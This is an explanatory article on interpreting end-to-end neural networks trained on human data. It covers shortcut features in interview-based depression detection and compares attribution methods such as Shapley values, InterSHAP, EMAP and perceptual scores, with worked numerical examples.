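# Explaining end-to-end deep networks trained on data from people

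## Networks trained on people's data and what it means to explain them

An end-to-end network is a neural network that learns every step from a raw or nearly raw recording to a final output, with no features chosen by hand. Researchers train such networks on human-subject data, which are recorded from people and include their choices, speech, faces, clinical tests, demonstrations of a task, and EEG (electroencephalography, the recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp). Older systems used a short list of measurements, such as speech rate, that a psychologist or engineer had picked, so anyone could look up the inputs. An end-to-end network forms its own features during training and stores them in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Explaining the network means working out what those features are.

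For example, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *It Hears, It Sees too*, built a network that takes in a recorded interview and classifies the participant as depressed or not. The interviews come from DAIC-WOZ, a collection of 189 conversations in which an animated interviewer called Ellie, operated by a person in another room, asks about daily life, sleep and past treatment. Each participant also filled in the PHQ-8, an eight-item questionnaire about the previous two weeks. Total scores range from 0 to 24, and 10 or more counts as depressed.

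The network takes three modalities, or kinds of input: sound, facial measurements and words. An audio encoder turns the raw waveform into one vector (a list of numbers) for every 40 milliseconds, so the system is end-to-end for sound. A visual encoder does the same for the facial measurements. The system is only nearly end-to-end for faces, because it uses these measurements in place of video, which the collection does not release. The network adds the two vectors for each moment, and a language model with about seven billion weights combines the sums with the transcript to produce the verdict.

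The input is also a sequence, and the order of its parts carries information. For example, a long pause after a question about therapy may differ in meaning from one after a greeting. Order matters just as much when a network learns from demonstrations to follow a policy, a rule that chooses an action in each state of a task. Zhao and colleagues cut each interview into stretches of at most two minutes, ran the network on 200 stretches at each of three lengths, and took a vote among the lengths.

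The measure of success was F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when a classifier finds most of the depressed participants and raises few false alarms. On 35 people held back for comparing versions of the model, the language model scored 0.564 from text alone. The score rose to 0.720 when sound was added, to 0.789 when faces were added, and to 0.844 with voting.

The training set behind these figures has 107 people, 30 of them labelled "depressed". A network with seven billion weights is overparameterised for this task, meaning it has so many adjustable weights that many different settings fit the training data equally well. Zhao and colleagues adjusted only a small set of added weights in the last stage, which leaves fewer possible settings, but 107 labels are still too few to determine a single one. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2021), in *Challenges for cognitive decoding using deep learning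 methods*, count overparameterisation among the reasons deep networks succeed. However, it makes the networks harder to explain, because two settings can score alike and depend on different features.

### Three questions that one explanation may seem to answer

Concluding that depression is audible in the voice because adding sound raises the result from 0.564 to 0.720 confuses three questions. The first is which features this network uses, meaning that its output would change if they changed. The second is which features are associated with the label in the data, regardless of what any network does with them. The third is what was happening in the person.

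In *DAIC-WOZ*, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) trained two kinds of network to detect depression from the interviews, each once on the participant's answers alone and once on Ellie's questions alone. Both kinds did better with Ellie's questions. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, scored an F1 of 0.84 from the questions and 0.72 from the answers. A graph-based network that works from keywords scored 0.88 and 0.85. The graph network gives every word its own probability of depression, so Burdisso and colleagues could see where in each interview the informative words fell. Most were in one stretch past the halfway point, where Ellie asks things like "do you still go to therapy now" and "why did you stop". She asks about these things after a participant has said yes to an earlier question about mental health. The transformer still scored 0.84 when trained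 on only the second half of Ellie's questions, but 0.60 when trained on only the first half.

The network therefore uses Ellie's follow-up questions, which are associated with the label because of how the interview branches. It has picked up a history of treatment that the participant had already stated aloud, although its input contains none of the participant's words. A feature like this, which predicts the label in one dataset without being what the label is about, is a shortcut.

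Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, found the same thing in ANDROIDS, a collection of Italian interviews, where a transformer scored 0.98 from the questions and 0.79 from the answers. The advantage of the questions does not always carry over to new people. On the DAIC-WOZ test set, their transformer did worse from questions (0.53) than from answers (0.68). Zhao and colleagues removed the interviewer's voice from their network's input but kept the interviewer's words, so the network could also have learned to rely on the questions, and an F1 score cannot show whether it did.

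The studies disagree more about the voice. In *SIGMA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used E-DAIC, an enlarged collection of 275 interviews. Swapping audio between participants changed none of their network's predictions, while swapping transcripts changed 81 to 82 percent, so the network makes almost no use of sound. But it received sound as summary measurements for each utterance and started from a text model with frozen weights, which gave it little opportunity or reason to learn from the voice. In *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning*, Weber, Weber and Lopez Alcaraz (2025) found a third pattern on DAIC-WOZ by averaging the outputs of separate sound and text networks. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen depressed participant gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other participant, where 0.5 is guessing. Sound alone gave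 0.42, text alone 0.60, and the two together 0.73. Each of these results describes a particular network. Zhao and colleagues also caution that because they built their model around audio, removing the audio may simply disrupt how it works.

Tang and colleagues also found a reason to distrust some earlier voice-only results. Programs usually pad short recordings with zeros to a common length, and a network that processes the padding can detect how long the interview lasted. By using the padding, networks restricted to sound or to faces reached an agreement of about 0.2 with the questionnaire (1 would be perfect, 0 none). When the sound network could no longer use the padding, its agreement fell to 0.002. A simple formula that used only the number of utterances reached 0.141. The sound network's earlier score therefore reflected the length of the conversation and was not evidence about voices.

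Conversely, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that a network may use an input that is unrelated to the label. Such an input, called a suppressor variable, helps by cancelling noise in another input.

Even a feature that comes from the participant and predicts the label may only partly answer the question about the person. Ishikawa and Duke (2026), in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, compared stretches of E-DAIC interviews dense in talk of symptoms with stretches from the same participants that had little of it. The text model's probability of depression was 0.422 higher on the dense stretches, while the audio model's barely changed (−0.004). Talk of symptoms is good clinical evidence, but a network that responds to it has not detected a subtle effect of depression on language.

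### Why data from people are hard to learn from and to explain

The official E-DAIC test set has only 56 participants, and Ishikawa and Duke found that it cannot be used to rank models reliably. Of the 96 configurations they tried, the one that did best in cross-validation on the other participants came twentieth on the test set. The configuration that came first on the test set stayed first in only 32.3 percent of random resamplings of the test participants. Scores on development data can also overstate performance. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) puts recent speech systems on DAIC-WOZ at 0.80 to 0.83 on development data, while held-out tests of similar systems on the two collections give roughly the mid-0.50s to the high 0.60s. Zhao and colleagues are an exception, with 0.825 on the test set. If it is uncertain which of two models predicts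 better, an account of the features behind the better one is poorly supported.

Each participant supplies many measurements, and these overlap. Thomas and colleagues describe a typical brain-imaging study as having tens to hundreds of people, with a few hundred brain volumes from each person and several hundred thousand voxels (small cubes of tissue) in each volume. Signals in neighbouring voxels rise and fall together, so a network can draw the same information from any of them, and blanking out one at random may not change its output.

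People also differ in stable ways unrelated to the label. *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity* (Yeh, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) measured pitch, loudness and word length in DAIC-WOZ and averaged them over each speaker's words. Averages from two halves of an interview correlated at 0.84 to 0.996, but their correlation with depression severity never exceeded 0.044 in either direction. In a second group, who recorded video diaries for up to 90 days, day-to-day changes in these measures hardly followed day-to-day symptoms of post-traumatic stress. A deep network could extract more from a voice than these simple measures, but they show how much easier it is to learn who is speaking than how that person feels. Recognising the speaker can itself be a shortcut. In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (Yeh, Sun and colleagues, 2026), accuracy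 fell from 97.65 to 58.74 percent under subject-disjoint testing, in which no test speaker appears in the training data.

Finally, the labels are judgements. PHQ-8 scores come from participants' own answers, and the ANDROIDS diagnoses come from clinicians. Watawana and colleagues had to correct several E-DAIC labels that contradicted the participants' questionnaire scores. For one Chinese collection, Ishikawa and Duke tried three defensible cut-offs between depressed and not depressed, and the same network scored 0.127, 0.361 and 0.446. Labels for faces may not come from the person pictured at all. Xiao (2024), in *Post-hoc and manifold explanations analysis of facial expression*, trained a network on photographs that strangers had rated from 1 to 9 for traits such as "trustworthy" and "kind". Ratings from two random halves of the raters correlated at 0.84 for "happy" and 0.72 for "unfriendly",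 while the network's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.91 and 0.83. Because the network predicts the impression a face makes, even a perfect explanation of it would only explain first impressions.

### Attribution

Most explanations of such networks take the form of an attribution: a score for each input, or group of inputs, meant to say how much it contributed to an output. Write $f(x)$ for the output, say the score for "depressed", and $x_i$ for the $i$-th input. The gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly. Gradient times input multiplies this slope by the input's own value:

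$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Suppose $f = 3x_1 + x_2$, and a participant has $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 4$. The gradients are 3 and 1, which ranks the first input higher. Gradient times input gives 3 and 4, which ranks the second higher, and these two scores add up to the output, 7. Both rankings are valid, because the gradient measures how a small change in an input would affect the output, while the product measures how much each input contributes to this particular output. In a deep network the gradient varies with the input, so the products need not add up to the output. Gradient times input also gives an input of zero a score of zero, even when the zero is informative, as silence may be.

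The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. It averages what an input adds to the output over all orders in which the inputs could be added. With two inputs there are only two orders. If $v$ stands for the result with a given set of inputs present, the first input receives

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

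and the second receives the same with the roles exchanged. The result need not be a single prediction; it can also be a model's accuracy. Take the figures from Weber and colleagues, and let 0.50, the value of guessing, stand for no input at all. Sound then gets half of (0.42 − 0.50) plus half of (0.73 − 0.60), which is 0.025. Text gets 0.205. Together they make up the whole gain over guessing, 0.23. Most of that gain is an interaction, the part that two inputs produce only together: 0.73 − 0.60 − 0.42 + 0.50 = 0.21. The Shapley value splits it down the middle, so the 0.025 for sound consists of a loss of 0.08 on its own and a half share, 0.105, of something neither input achieves alone. The single number hides this.

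An attribution is faithful if it is true of what the network does, and plausible if it looks convincing to a person. Deng, Luz and de la Fuente Garcia (2023), in *Hierarchical attention interpretation*, trained a network on the sound and words of video blogs and displayed the highest-scoring words in one correctly classified blog. These included "depression", "myself" and "bad", which a clinician would find plausible. But Deng and colleagues did not test whether the prediction depends on those words, and the list would look just as convincing if the prediction did not depend on them. Xiao's heatmap for "happy", which highlights the middle of the face, is also plausible but has not been shown to be faithful.

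### Four checks on an explanation

One way to check an attribution method is to randomise the network's weights and see whether the scores change, as they should if they describe what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced this check for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the attribution each time. Scores from the plain gradient changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, stayed the same. Gradient times input fell in between. The outline of a bird remained visible after much of the network was random, because the input's own values shape the picture, but the signed ranking of the pixels bore no relation to the original. An attribution that fails the check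 cannot be describing the learned weights, though one that passes is not necessarily correct. The result also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Guided Backpropagation passed the check on purpose-built images where only one of several objects determined the label.

Researchers can also test an attribution method on data they built themselves, where they know which features matter. They train a network on the data and check whether the method finds those features. Haufe and colleagues cite brain scans with artificial lesions added. For choice data, the equivalent is a simulated decision maker whose rule the researchers wrote. This test is limited because planting a feature determines what is associated with the label, but an overparameterised network may still have found another way to make the same predictions. Artificial data may also be simpler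 than the data real participants produce.

A more direct test of whether a fixed network uses an input is to remove that input and measure what changes. This is a form of ablation, which also includes replacing an input, or removing or replacing part of the network. In the version Thomas and colleagues describe, an input's score is the network's output $f(x)$ minus its output with that input blanked out. If the inputs an explanation ranks highest matter to the network, removing them should hurt its predictions more than removing others. But a blanked input may resemble nothing in the training data, so the output may change because the recording is now unusual rather than because the network relied on that input. Swapping in another participant's audio, as Tang and colleagues did, keeps each stream realistic, although the voice and words then belong to different people.

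Retraining without the input avoids testing a network on data unlike its training data. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed this in 2019 as ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The method deletes the inputs that an attribution ranks highest from both the training and test data, trains a new network, and measures how far accuracy falls. But the new network may rely on different inputs than the original did. If voice and words carry the same information, a network retrained without the voice may score as well as the original, even if the original relied heavily on the voice. Retraining therefore measures how well a network can predict from the remaining data, which is closer to the question of association than to the question of use.

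## How attribution divides credit between words, voice and images

Attribution methods such as gradient times input give each input number its own score, but a voice or an image reaches a network as thousands of numbers. To say how much the voice contributed, a researcher needs a rule for combining those scores. The researcher must also decide how to credit an effect that voice and words produce only together, and what to feed the network in place of a modality when testing without it. Published methods differ in these choices, so they can produce very different scores for the same network.

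### Pooling the scores of a modality

*MAEA* (Jain, Tamarapalli and colleagues, 2023) studied policies for ALFRED, a set of household tasks in a simulated home, such as throwing a chilled slice of tomato in the bin. At each step, a policy receives the current camera image, the previous action and a written instruction. A separate part of the network turns each input into a vector, and a later layer fuses the vectors to choose the next action.

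The output to be explained is the probability of the action that the policy ranks highest. Every number that enters the fusion layer gets a gradient-times-input score for that output, $a_i$. The L2 norm then pools the scores within each modality $m$:

$$A_m = \sqrt{\sum_{i \in m} a_i^2}$$

Dividing each $A_m$ by the sum of all three gives a percentage for vision, language and previous action.

The choice of norm affects how much credit each modality gets. Suppose the image has the scores 3, 0, 0, 0 and the instruction has 1, 1, 1, 1. The L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the scores, gives the image 3 out of 7, or 43 percent. The L2 norm gives it 3 out of 5, or 60 percent, and taking only the largest score gives it 75 percent. Jain and colleagues preferred the L2 norm because it includes every score but gives little weight to the many that are close to zero. They also chose not to divide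 by the number of scores, so a modality with more scores can get more credit. All these norms ignore the sign, so evidence against an action counts as much as evidence for it.

Jain and colleagues compared four published policies, using trained versions and versions with random weights. They give the percentages only as a chart, but describe the pattern in words:

| Policy | Before training | After training |
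|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Mostly previous action | Balanced, with vision somewhat ahead |
| MOCA | Mostly previous action | Language slightly ahead |
| ET | Previous action and vision, very little language | Vision far ahead |
| HiTUT | Balanced | Balanced, with vision somewhat ahead |

An untrained policy has learned nothing, so its percentages reflect only its design. Training changed the percentages substantially for three of the policies, so the scores pass a rough version of the weight-randomisation check. HiTUT's percentages were already balanced before training, so its even split afterwards may mostly reflect its design. HiTUT was also the most successful policy, and Jain and colleagues observe that the better policies had more even percentages before training. However, four policies that differ in many other ways are too few to show that balance helps. The result for Baseline is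 also uncertain, because a plot in the appendix shows the previous action ahead of vision.

Jain and colleagues also calculated where in the instruction the attribution was centred at each stage of a task, and the results give some support to the scores. In MOCA, the policy for which language received the most credit, the centre moved steadily towards the end of the instruction as the task progressed, as expected if the policy follows the instruction in order. Baseline and ET showed no such trend.

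A planning program produced the action sequences in the ALFRED demonstrations, and crowd workers then wrote instructions to match. Because the actions did not come from people, the percentages cannot show how a policy uses the habits of a human demonstrator.

### Credit for a joint effect

A small example shows what these percentages leave out. Let $a$ stand for a participant's voice and $b$ for the same participant's words, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent. Suppose the network's output is

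$$f(a,b) = a + 0.5\,b + 1.5\,ab$$

The output is the log-odds of "depressed", ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of "depressed". The output is 3.0 (a probability of 95 percent) with voice and words together, 1.0 (73 percent) with voice alone, 0.5 (62 percent) with words alone, and 0 (50 percent) with neither.

The main effect of a modality is what it adds on its own, so voice has a main effect of 1.0 and words have 0.5. These make up only half of the output. The rest is the interaction:

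$$3.0 - 1.0 - 0.5 + 0 = 1.5$$

Such an interaction could arise if a flat voice counted for more when the participant was talking about feeling hopeless.

Gradient times input gives 2.5 to voice and 2.0 to words. These add up to 4.5, more than the output of 3.0, because each score contains the whole interaction. Shapley values avoid this double counting. Voice adds 1.0 if it is added first and 2.5 if it is added after words, an average of 1.75. Words add 0.5 or 2.0, an average of 1.25. The two values add up to the output, but each includes half of the interaction, 0.75, without showing it separately. A network with the output $1.75a + 1.25b$ has no interaction but would get the same Shapley values. If the sound failed, the words alone would give 0.5 in the first network and 1.25 in the second.

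Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, used Shapley values to measure what share of a prediction comes from each modality. They worked with networks that take an image and a text, and treated every word piece and every patch of the image as a separate player. Calculating exact values would mean running the network on every possible subset of these pieces, so they estimated them from a random sample of subsets. The text share is the total size of the text values divided by the total size of all values:

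$$\text{text share} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j|}$$

Because the share is computed from absolute values, positive and negative contributions don't cancel. If one word adds 2 to the output, another subtracts 2, and the image adds 1, the text has no net effect but gets a share of 80 percent. Parcalabescu and Frank wanted this because they were measuring whether a modality is active, not which way it pushes the output. Small estimation errors don't cancel either, so a modality cut into more pieces could gain credit from noise alone. They kept the number of patches close to the number of word pieces, which limits this problem.

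Their results contradict the idea that such networks all lean towards the same modality. When the task was to judge whether a caption matched a photograph, the text share on matching pairs was 35.5 percent for LXMERT, 50.3 percent for CLIP and 63.4 percent for one version of ALBEF. The share also depends on the data. With randomly chosen captions, LXMERT's text share rose to 62.8 percent. The score describes how the output arises, regardless of whether the output is correct. Another version of ALBEF accepted nearly every caption, right or wrong, and still had a text share of 64.1 percent on the matching ones.

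### Measuring the interaction separately

*Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models* (Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, 2024) introduced InterSHAP, which scores the interaction separately. It calculates the Shapley values, removes the interaction they contain, and reports that interaction as a share of the total. In the example, removing 0.75 from each Shapley value leaves the main effects of 1.0 and 0.5. The interaction is 1.5 out of 3.0, or 50 percent.

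Wenderoth and colleagues tested the score on artificial data in which they controlled how much the label depended on combining modalities. A trained network scored 98.0 percent when the label depended on a combination of two modalities and neither was useful alone, and 0.2 percent when one modality held all the information. With meaningless labels it scored 57.8 percent, although it could only guess. A high score therefore means that the output depends on combinations of modalities, but those combinations may be useless for prediction.

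For a whole dataset, the score depends on whether averaging or taking absolute values comes first. Suppose a second participant has the same main effects but an interaction of −1.5, perhaps because cheerful words and a flat voice cancel out. The two participants' interactions average to zero, so averaging first gives a score of 0 percent, while taking each person's absolute values first gives 50 percent. Wenderoth and colleagues recommend averaging first for an overall score and taking absolute values first to study individuals. The overall score can therefore be near zero even when individuals have strong interactions that differ from person to person.

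Recent studies have found fairly small interaction shares in networks trained on data from people. In *MSCR*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise emotions in CREMA-D, a collection of clips in which actors express emotions with face and voice. An existing training method gave an interaction share of 5.22 percent. Their own method, which rewards a network when its joint prediction beats the average of separate face and voice predictions, raised the share to 10.31 percent and accuracy from 85.1 to 86.4 percent. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports a rise in the interaction share from 5.78 to 7.32 percent on UR-FUNNY, a collection of talks labelled for humour, and from 1.34 to 2.54 percent on hospital records. By this measure, even networks trained to combine modalities mostly add up separate contributions.

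A network can predict better without more interaction between its data sources. In *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026) compared four ways of fusing tissue images and gene activity from 575 people with brain tumours. They scored each by the C-index, the chance that a network correctly orders two patients by survival. A simple design scored 0.636, with an interaction share of 4.82 percent. A design that lets each source adjust how the network weighs the other scored 0.814, with a share of 3.03 percent. Even a design that multiplies features of the two sources together had a share of 3.72 percent. The better designs therefore seem to have gained by extracting more from each source. However, Swift and colleagues used encoders trained separately on each source, and they leave open whether end-to-end training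 would produce more interaction.

These percentages are also hard to compare between papers. The formula Swift and colleagues print keeps the full Shapley values and adds half of the interaction as a third term. The Shapley values already include the interaction, so the share in the voice-and-words example falls from 50 percent to 0.75 out of 3.75, or 20 percent. An output that came entirely from an interaction would score 33 percent under this formula, but Swift and colleagues report 99.7 percent on artificial data of that kind, so their code may follow the original definition.

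### What stands in for an absent modality

A network built for voice and words usually cannot run on words alone, so researchers replace the voice with a substitute called the baseline. It may be zeros, the average of all recordings, or a recording of someone else.

In the example, 0 stood for an absent modality. Suppose instead that an average participant has $a = b = 0.5$, and that these averages replace whatever is absent. The participant's voice with average words gives 2.0, the participant's words with an average voice give 1.75, and average words with an average voice give 1.125. The interaction is now 3.0 − 2.0 − 1.75 + 1.125 = 0.375. The interaction share falls from 50 to 20 percent, although the network and the participant are unchanged.

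The share also depends on the scale of the output. Using the probabilities 95, 73, 62 and 50 percent instead of the log-odds gives a share of 22 percent, because probabilities bunch together as they approach 100 percent.

| Output | Absent modality replaced by | Voice | Words | Interaction | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | Zero | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| Log-odds | Average | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 20% |
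| Probability | Zero | 0.231 | 0.122 | 0.099 | 22% |

All three rows are correct, but they measure different things. With a baseline of zero, the scores show how this participant's output differs from the output for an empty recording. With the average as the baseline, the comparison is with the output for a typical person, which is often closer to what a clinician would want to know.

Real networks are just as sensitive to how the gap is filled. For the tumour network with the 3.03 percent share, Swift and colleagues had filled it with averages. Data from randomly chosen patients gave 3.51 percent, and zeros gave 12.13 percent. Switching from averages to zeros therefore changed the share more than switching among the four designs, whose shares ran from 3.03 to 4.82 percent. Swift and colleagues attribute the jump to zeros being unlike anything in the training data, and advise checking high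 interaction scores in other studies for the same problem.

No baseline is neutral. Even an average of many voices may not sound like any real voice. Gradient times input does not need a replacement input, but it implicitly uses a baseline of zero. If an encoder turns an empty recording into non-zero features, this method can give credit to a modality that was absent.

### Pairs of words and image regions

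An interaction score for whole modalities cannot show which word combined with which part of an image. *MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) calculates an interaction for every pair of a word and an image patch. For each pair, the method divides the image into 49 patches, hides a random selection of the other patches and words, and runs the network four times: with both the word and the patch visible, with only the patch, with only the word, and with neither. The four outputs are combined as in the voice-and-words example, and the result is averaged over 128 random selections.

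One test used a network that diagnoses rare genetic syndromes from a photograph of a face and a written question. For a patient whom the network correctly diagnosed with Cornelia de Lange syndrome, the question had strong positive interactions with the eyes, the area between the eyebrows and the groove above the upper lip. Doctors recognize features in these areas as signs of the syndrome. The network misdiagnosed another patient with the same syndrome as having Robinow syndrome, and the interactions around the eyes and mouth were mostly negative.

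A positive interaction does not mean the answer is correct, however. A different network correctly answered "no" when asked whether both dogs in a picture were white, and its interactions were mostly negative. It also wrongly gave "orange" as the colour of a white bottle top, with mostly positive interactions involving colourful objects elsewhere in the picture.

The medical examples are weaker evidence than the heatmaps make them look. Positive interactions made up 54 percent of the total for the correct diagnosis and 46 percent for the wrong one. Sampling noise alone would give about 50 percent, so a difference this small between two photographs could easily be chance. Wang and Wang also replaced hidden patches with zeros, the same choice that inflated the interaction share in the tumour study.

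*MultiViz* (2022) analyzes a network in four stages. The first measures the importance of each modality, and the second looks for interactions between them. The second stage can use second-order gradients, which measure how the gradient for a word changes when part of the image changes. In the voice-and-words example the second-order gradient is 1.5, and in any network that simply adds its modalities it is zero. The last two stages, which *MultiViz* adds to the other methods, examine which inputs activate the features inside the network and how the network combines those features into a prediction. This can distinguish two networks that give a word and an image region the same credit but process them differently.

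A negative interaction can mean that two inputs are redundant or that they conflict. Suppose a word and an image patch each add 2 to the output alone, and together they also add 2. The interaction is 2 − 2 − 2 = −2, and the pair is redundant because either one can replace the other. If each adds 1 alone but together they add nothing, the interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 = −2, but the two conflict. Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers*, introduced a separate score for redundancy, which is high when the joint effect is positive and close to the larger of the two individual effects. The score is 2 for the redundant pair and 0 for the conflicting one.

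Kim and colleagues built a network with separate components for evidence found in one modality, evidence that needs both, and evidence that both contain. They tested whether the pairs of features with the strongest positive interaction scores matter by hiding them. In predicting film genres from posters and plot summaries, the network's F1 was 0.679. Hiding these pairs reduced it to 0.560, but hiding random pairs of important features reduced it to 0.570, so most of the drop came from losing important features of any kind. The choice of pairs mattered more for classifying screens of mobile apps, where accuracy fell from 0.548 to 0.514 with random pairs hidden and to 0.480 with interacting pairs hidden. For detecting hate speech in tweets, accuracy was practically the same with either kind of pair hidden (0.6796 and 0.6798). The test used one trained network per task, so it is weak evidence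 that the highest-scoring pairs matter most.

### Scores based on lost accuracy

All the scores so far divide up a network's output. Another group of methods measures how much accuracy the network loses when a modality stops carrying information. In *Perceptual Score*, Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021) shuffle one modality among the test examples, so that each question, for instance, comes with the video from a different example. The score is the accuracy on the original data minus the accuracy on the shuffled data. To compare tasks, they divide the score by the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, and to compare networks, they divide it by the network's own accuracy.

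The method exposed a shortcut in SocialIQ, a test of social understanding. A network receives a video of people, a question about them and a proposed answer, and must decide whether the answer is correct. The network that Gat and colleagues examined was right 67.38 percent of the time. Shuffling the videos lowered its accuracy by 2.96 percentage points, and shuffling the questions lowered it by 2.19. Shuffling the answers lowered it by 10.27 points, to the level of always guessing the most common label. Gat and colleagues then trained a network on the answers alone, which reached 68.65 percent because correct answers tended to be positive in tone and incorrect ones negative. An off-the-shelf program for detecting positive and negative language got 66.7 percent right without any training on the task.

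Like gradient times input, this method counts an interaction more than once. In the voice-and-words example, losing the voice lowers the output by 2.5 and losing the words lowers it by 2.0, and each drop includes the whole interaction. For this reason Chen and colleagues, who use shuffling during training, treat the resulting change only as a proxy for how much the model relies on a modality. *SHAPE* (2022) avoids the double counting by applying Shapley values to accuracy.

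*SHAPE* also identifies a problem with shuffling. Replacing a depressed participant's voice with that of another depressed participant may leave the prediction correct or even improve it, while using the voice of someone who is not depressed is likely to make it worse. These effects can partly cancel in a plain average, so *SHAPE* calculates separate scores for swaps within a class and swaps between classes.

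Parcalabescu and Frank object to using accuracy at all to measure how much a network relies on each input. If a network relies on an image but misreads it, the answer is wrong with or without the image, so the image appears not to matter. Accuracy can also mislead when the task is to decide whether an image and a caption match. A network that correctly rejects a picture of a dog with a caption about a cat will probably also reject that caption with another random picture, so its accuracy stays the same even if it relied heavily on both inputs.

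Parcalabescu and Frank illustrate the disagreement with LXMERT answering questions about images. Gat and colleagues had found that shuffling the questions lowered its accuracy by 41.56 points and shuffling the images lowered it by 32.51, and concluded that it relies more on text. Parcalabescu and Frank found a text share of 51.5 percent on the same kind of task and called the network balanced. The two results are closer than these conclusions suggest, because the accuracy losses correspond to a text share of 56 percent. Parcalabescu and Frank also argue that LXMERT prefers images, but they base this on a different task, matching captions to images, where the text share was 41.9 percent. LXMERT may rely on different inputs for different tasks.

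Accuracy can also show whether interactions are useful. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, developed a method called EMAP that removes the interactions from a network's predictions and checks whether accuracy falls. It runs the network on every text in the test set paired with every image, including pairs that do not belong together. With $N$ examples, the new prediction for text $t_i$ and image $v_i$ is

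$$\hat f(t_i, v_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_i, v_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_j, v_i) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(t_j, v_k)$$

Hessel and Lee approximate a model's output for a text-image pair by adding the average output for the text to the average output for the image, then subtracting the overall average. They proved that no other sum of a text score and an image score comes closer to the original outputs, measured by squared error over all the pairs.

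Removing interactions with EMAP reduced a network's accuracy from 99.0 to 53.8 percent, close to chance, on artificial data that required an interaction. It also reduced LXMERT's accuracy from 70.3 to 40.5 percent on a set of questions about images designed to require both text and image. Hessel and Lee also tested seven tasks based on social media posts, such as judging the intent of an Instagram post or the sentiment of a tweet. On many of these, removing interactions lowered accuracy little or not at all, even when the network had outperformed a simpler one that could not use interactions. A complex network's better score is therefore weak evidence that it relies on interactions between modalities.

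EMAP and InterSHAP can give opposite impressions of the same network. Suppose the participant from the voice-and-words example, whose output is 3.0, is joined by another for whom $a$ and $b$ are both 0. The first participant's words give 3.0 with their own voice and 0.5 with the other voice, an average of 1.75. The first participant's voice gives 3.0 with their own words and 1.0 with the other words, an average of 2.0. The average over all four combinations is 1.125, so the prediction without interactions is 1.75 + 2.0 − 1.125 = 2.625, or a probability of 93 percent. This prediction still classifies the participant as depressed, so EMAP shows no loss of accuracy for that person, although InterSHAP with a baseline of zero attributes half of the output to the interaction.

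## Ranking the decisions and moments that matter in a sequence

The scores described so far explain one output at a time. A policy that plays a game or carries out an instruction produces hundreds of outputs, and many may not affect how the task ends. Some explanations therefore rank the moments in a sequence by how much each one affects the outcome. A researcher can test a policy's decision by changing it and running the task again. Events in a recording of a person, such as a customer's bank history, can't be rerun, so the researcher can only change what the network receives.

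### Replacing decisions with a default action

*Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Sun and colleagues, 2020) ranks a policy's decisions with spectrum-based fault localisation, a technique from software testing. To find the fault in a program, the technique records which lines of code run in each test, and gives the highest suspicion scores to lines that run often in failing tests and rarely in passing ones. For a policy, each state of the task replaces a line of code, and ignoring the policy in that state corresponds to running the line.

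The user first chooses a default action, a pass condition and a way of grouping states. The default action replaces the policy's choice; in the main experiments, the default was to repeat the previous action. The pass condition sorts runs into passes and failures, for example by whether the total reward reached a threshold. Grouping is necessary because the same state may never occur twice. In CartPole, where the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, Pouget and colleagues rounded the positions and speeds and dropped their signs. For Atari video games, they shrank the screen to 18 by 14 greyscale pixels.

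A program then runs the policy 5,000 times for CartPole and 1,000 times for each Atari game. When a run first reaches a state, the program switches that state to the default action with a probability of 0.4 in CartPole and 0.2 in the Atari games. Whether or not it switches, the choice holds for the rest of the run. When the run ends, the program records the run's result, pass or fail, for every state visited, along with whether the run used the policy's action or the default there.

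Let $F_d$ and $P_d$ be the numbers of failures and passes among runs that used the default action in a state, and let $F_\pi$ be the number of failures among runs that used the policy's action there. One of the four formulas that Pouget and colleagues took from software testing is the Ochiai score:

$$\frac{F_d}{\sqrt{(F_d+F_\pi)(F_d+P_d)}}$$

The score is high when the default action usually ends in failure and most failures involve the default action. Suppose 100 runs visited each of two states:

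| State | Default action | Policy's action | Ochiai score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 failures, 10 passes | 12 failures, 48 passes | 0.73 |
| B | 17 failures, 23 passes | 25 failures, 35 passes | 0.41 |

State A's score is 30 divided by the square root of 42 × 40. Runs that took the default action there failed 75 percent of the time, and runs that took the policy's action failed 20 percent of the time, so the decision matters. In state B, the failure rates were 43 and 42 percent, so the decision makes almost no difference.

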